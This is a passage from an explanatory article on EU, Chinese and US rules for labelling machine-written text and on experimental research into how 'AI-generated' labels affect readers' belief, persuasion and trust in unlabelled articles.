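The content farm needs a label even if every statement in the article is true. It can't avoid the duty by registering outside the EU if it expects readers there. It could hire an editor to qualify for the exemption, but an editor paid $30 an hour who spent ten minutes on each article would add $5 per article. That would more than triple the cost per page of the network that DoubleVerify examined, which was under $2.25. Falsely claiming to have reviewed the articles would be much cheaper, but a site that publishes 500 articles in a day under one editor's name would have trouble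 defending that claim, since ten minutes on each would take 83 hours.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A content farm with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €60,000, which could be less than it earns by leaving the labels off.

An individual who runs the anonymous account as a purely personal activity does not have to label the article. A state agency, or a person who regularly earns money from the account, must label it if the posts are aimed at readers in the EU. But an authority would have to identify the operator and then enforce a fine abroad. Article 50 does not require the social network to label text when it only distributes it for someone else. The European Commission does encourage platforms to preserve marks and labels, and other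 EU laws may require more of them.

The operator could also use an open-weight model. Article 50 still applies to providers that release an AI system under an open licence, but it covers complete AI systems and does not explicitly cover the models inside them. The Commission only encourages companies that release a model on its own to build in a mark.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with Article 50. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way.

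For text, the code asks AI companies to:

- Watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. If the text is in a file format that can hold metadata, they must add a signed record as well.
- Provide a free test for their marks. They may restrict the test for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because its results can be misleading. The restriction is supposed to end once better tests are available.
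- Make their watermark tests work together by 2 February 2027. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, they could do this with a shared test or with a public signal in the content that indicates which company's test to use. Newsrooms would then no longer have to try each company's test in turn.

The 200-token threshold excludes most social media posts and comments, so a bot that writes one-line replies may never produce a text that needs a watermark. Offering a detector that works without a mark is optional under the code, because such detectors were not considered mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

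Publishers who sign agree to put a label with the letters "AI" where readers will see it without clicking, for example near the headline. They may limit the label to the machine-written part of an article. The EU offers free icons that read "AI generated" and "AI modified", after user tests in several countries found that the added word made the label clearer.

As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for AI companies and 219 the section for publishers, so 56 had signed both. Mistral and the three companies with text watermarks have signed the section for AI companies. The list does not include xAI, which makes Grok, or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. All three still have to comply with Article 50 if they offer their systems in the EU.

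Few signatories of the publishers' section are news organisations. The signatories include Lufthansa, the fashion company Bulgari and many advertising agencies, along with several Lithuanian and Greek news sites, such as Delfi and Dimokratia. Newspapers have little reason to sign if they expect to rely on the exemption, because their existing editorial procedures can be enough to qualify for it.

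### China and the United States

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text as well as images, audio and video. They differ from Article 50 mainly in how much they require of platforms:

| Law | Does it cover a machine-written article? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, if it concerns the public interest and the exemption does not apply | AI companies and publishers |
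| China's labelling measures (2025) | Yes | AI companies, people who post the text, and platforms |
| California's AI Transparency Act | No, only images, video and audio | AI companies with over 1 million monthly users |
| California's bot law (2019) | Only if an automated account uses it deceptively to sell something or influence a vote | The account's operator |
| Texas's election deepfake law (2019) | No, only video | People who make and distribute the video |

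In China, AI services that generate text must add a visible notice at the beginning, at the end or in another suitable place, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Users can ask for text without the visible notice, but they then become responsible for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months. Anyone who posts machine-written text must declare it. The rules have no exemption for text that an editor has reviewed.

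Chinese platforms have to check uploaded files for the hidden label. If they find neither a label nor a declaration but see other signs of AI, they must mark the content as suspected AI. This could catch some of the text that Article 50 misses, such as a post from an anonymous account. But plain text loses the hidden label when it is copied, so platforms have to rely on something like a detector, which sometimes mistakes human writing for AI.

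US state laws have focused on imitations of people's faces and voices. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to mark images, video and audio, but not text. Lawmakers moved its start date to August 2026. The state's older bot law can apply to text, but only when software runs an account almost entirely, so it doesn't cover a person who posts a chatbot's article under a false name. Two federal bills introduced in 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, did not become law.

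### Labels and belief

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports the most informative experiments on short news texts. In the first, 1,976 Americans each saw 16 headlines in the style of Facebook posts. Half the headlines were true and half were false, and ChatGPT had written half of each. Some participants rated how accurate the headlines were and others rated how likely they would be to share them, both on a scale from 1 to 6.

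The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the headlines' accuracy ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average, while the label "False" lowered them by 9.33 percentage points. The AI label had similar effects on true and false headlines, so it did not help people tell them apart. Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, and a label that took about 0.2 points off both would leave that difference unchanged.

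When Altay and Gilardi deliberately mislabelled human-written headlines as AI-generated, the headlines' accuracy ratings also fell by 2.11 percentage points, and people's willingness to share them fell by 3.61 points. A reporter whose work a platform wrongly labels would therefore lose a little credibility and a few readers.

A second experiment, with 3,003 Americans and Britons, tested why people distrust the label. Some participants received an explanation of what "AI-generated" meant:

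| Explanation | Effect of the label, in points on the six-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10 |
| AI improved the clarity and style of a journalist's article | No significant effect |
| AI wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources | No significant effect |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

People who received no explanation reacted almost as if AI had done everything. So if a newspaper labels an article because a model wrote the first draft, readers will probably assume that no journalist was involved. The EU's separate "AI modified" icon may reduce this misunderstanding, but it could mean anything from a corrected paragraph to a rewritten article.

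Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found a similar effect with a full article. They showed 3,861 British adults a story about universal basic income in the style of a BBC web page. Half saw a notice at the end that ChatGPT had generated the report. The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, correctly labelling every AI headline lowered accuracy ratings by 0.21 points on a six-point scale, or 4.2% of its range.

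That agreement is reassuring because Wang and colleagues used a random sample of the British population, whereas most studies use volunteers from online panels. However, they put their notice after the article. The EU code asks for a label at the beginning, which could have a different effect. They also found that the label did less damage when they had first told participants how widely people use generative AI, so the effect may shrink as readers get used to AI.

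Other results are less consistent. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review from May 2026, covered 47 studies, 28 of which reported how attributing news to AI affected its credibility. Most of the 28 found no effect or one that depended on factors such as the topic. The Debrief reported on an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false science posts seem more credible and correct ones less credible. A label with that effect would be worse than no label, but Altay and Gilardi had over ten times as many participants and did not find this pattern in news headlines.

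### Labels and persuasion

Readers can slightly doubt an article and still accept its argument. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the notice made people less interested in universal basic income but had no significant effect on their support for it.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a machine-written message about one of four policies, such as paying student athletes. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. On average, the messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

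The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. A small effect is therefore possible, but probably not one larger than about a fifth of the message's total influence. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, so most had not ignored it. Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant effect on perceived accuracy, unlike the two studies of news.

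The word "expert" may explain part of this difference, because it could have offset any distrust of AI. A label on a real article would usually read only "AI". Gallegos and colleagues also corrected factual errors in the messages and chose policies that few people had strong views about. If the arguments were good, people had reason to accept them regardless of who wrote them.

Text can also mislead readers even when it is labeled as AI-generated. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, false information about trickle-down economics influenced people whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI. Altay and Gilardi recommend labeling a story as false when fact-checkers have shown that it is, because an AI label doesn't tell readers whether the story is accurate.

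### Undeserved trust in unlabelled text

Labels may also change how people read unlabeled articles. Readers who see "AI" on some articles may conclude that the others are human-written and perhaps more reliable.

Only the first conclusion may be justified. Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles are machine-written, and 10 of those are fabrications by an influence operation. Honest publishers label 80 of the other 90, and the operation labels none. For simplicity, suppose also that all the human-written articles are genuine:

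| | All 1,000 articles | The 920 without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 100 (10%) | 20 (2.2%) |
| Fabricated | 10 (1.0%) | 10 (1.1%) |

An unlabelled article is now much more likely to be human-written, but it is also slightly more likely to be a fabrication, because labelling has removed only honest articles from the unlabelled group. A reader who trusts unlabelled articles more is making the mistake that the people running the operation would want. The editorial exemption adds to the confusion because it lets publishers lawfully leave many machine-written articles unlabelled.

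The best evidence that labels can make readers trust unlabelled content more comes from studies of images. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which had 11,044 participants, labelling only some AI-generated content made the rest seem more authentic. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that false claims beside human-made images became more credible when labels were in use. It is uncertain how far these results apply to text, because an AI label on a photograph suggests that the event may never have happened, whereas AI-written text can accurately describe a real event.

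Altay and Gilardi looked for the effect in text and found no significant change in how people rated unlabelled headlines. Their second experiment was a weak test because they told all participants, including those who saw no labels, that any AI-generated headline would be labelled. Both groups therefore had the same reason to think that the unlabelled headlines were human-written. The first experiment had no such instruction and is better evidence, but it lasted only a few minutes, so it can't show what people would assume after years of seeing labels on some articles and not others.

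### The case for labels on grounds of honesty

A label can be worthwhile even if it changes nobody's opinion. According to the EU code, its labels are meant to tell people that a text is artificial in origin, not whether it is trustworthy. By that standard, the result of Gallegos and colleagues does not mean that labels fail. They also note that labels can help people decide what to read.

The argument is strongest for text with a byline. When a site publishes a column under a reporter's name, it tells readers that the reporter wrote it. Subscribers may care about this even if the column is accurate, because they want to support reporters or know whom to ask about a mistake. If a model wrote the column, the site has misled them about what they are paying for. Readers similarly expect a newspaper to identify advertisements, even for products they would have bought anyway. A clear label ends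 the deception, because labelled text is not presented as a person's work and so is not deepfake text.

One objection is that honest publishers lose some readers by labelling, while content farms that ignore the law keep theirs. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which reviews research on labels, cites studies in which people engaged less with labelled content, and warns that this could discourage disclosure. The exemption partly answers the objection, because a publisher can avoid the label by having someone check the article properly. If the risk of losing readers persuades more publishers to have articles checked, that would help readers more than a label.

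Another objection is that the label gives many readers a false impression of an article that a reporter researched and a model drafted. A short description of what the model did, like the one on Oregon Live's weather forecasts, would be more honest.
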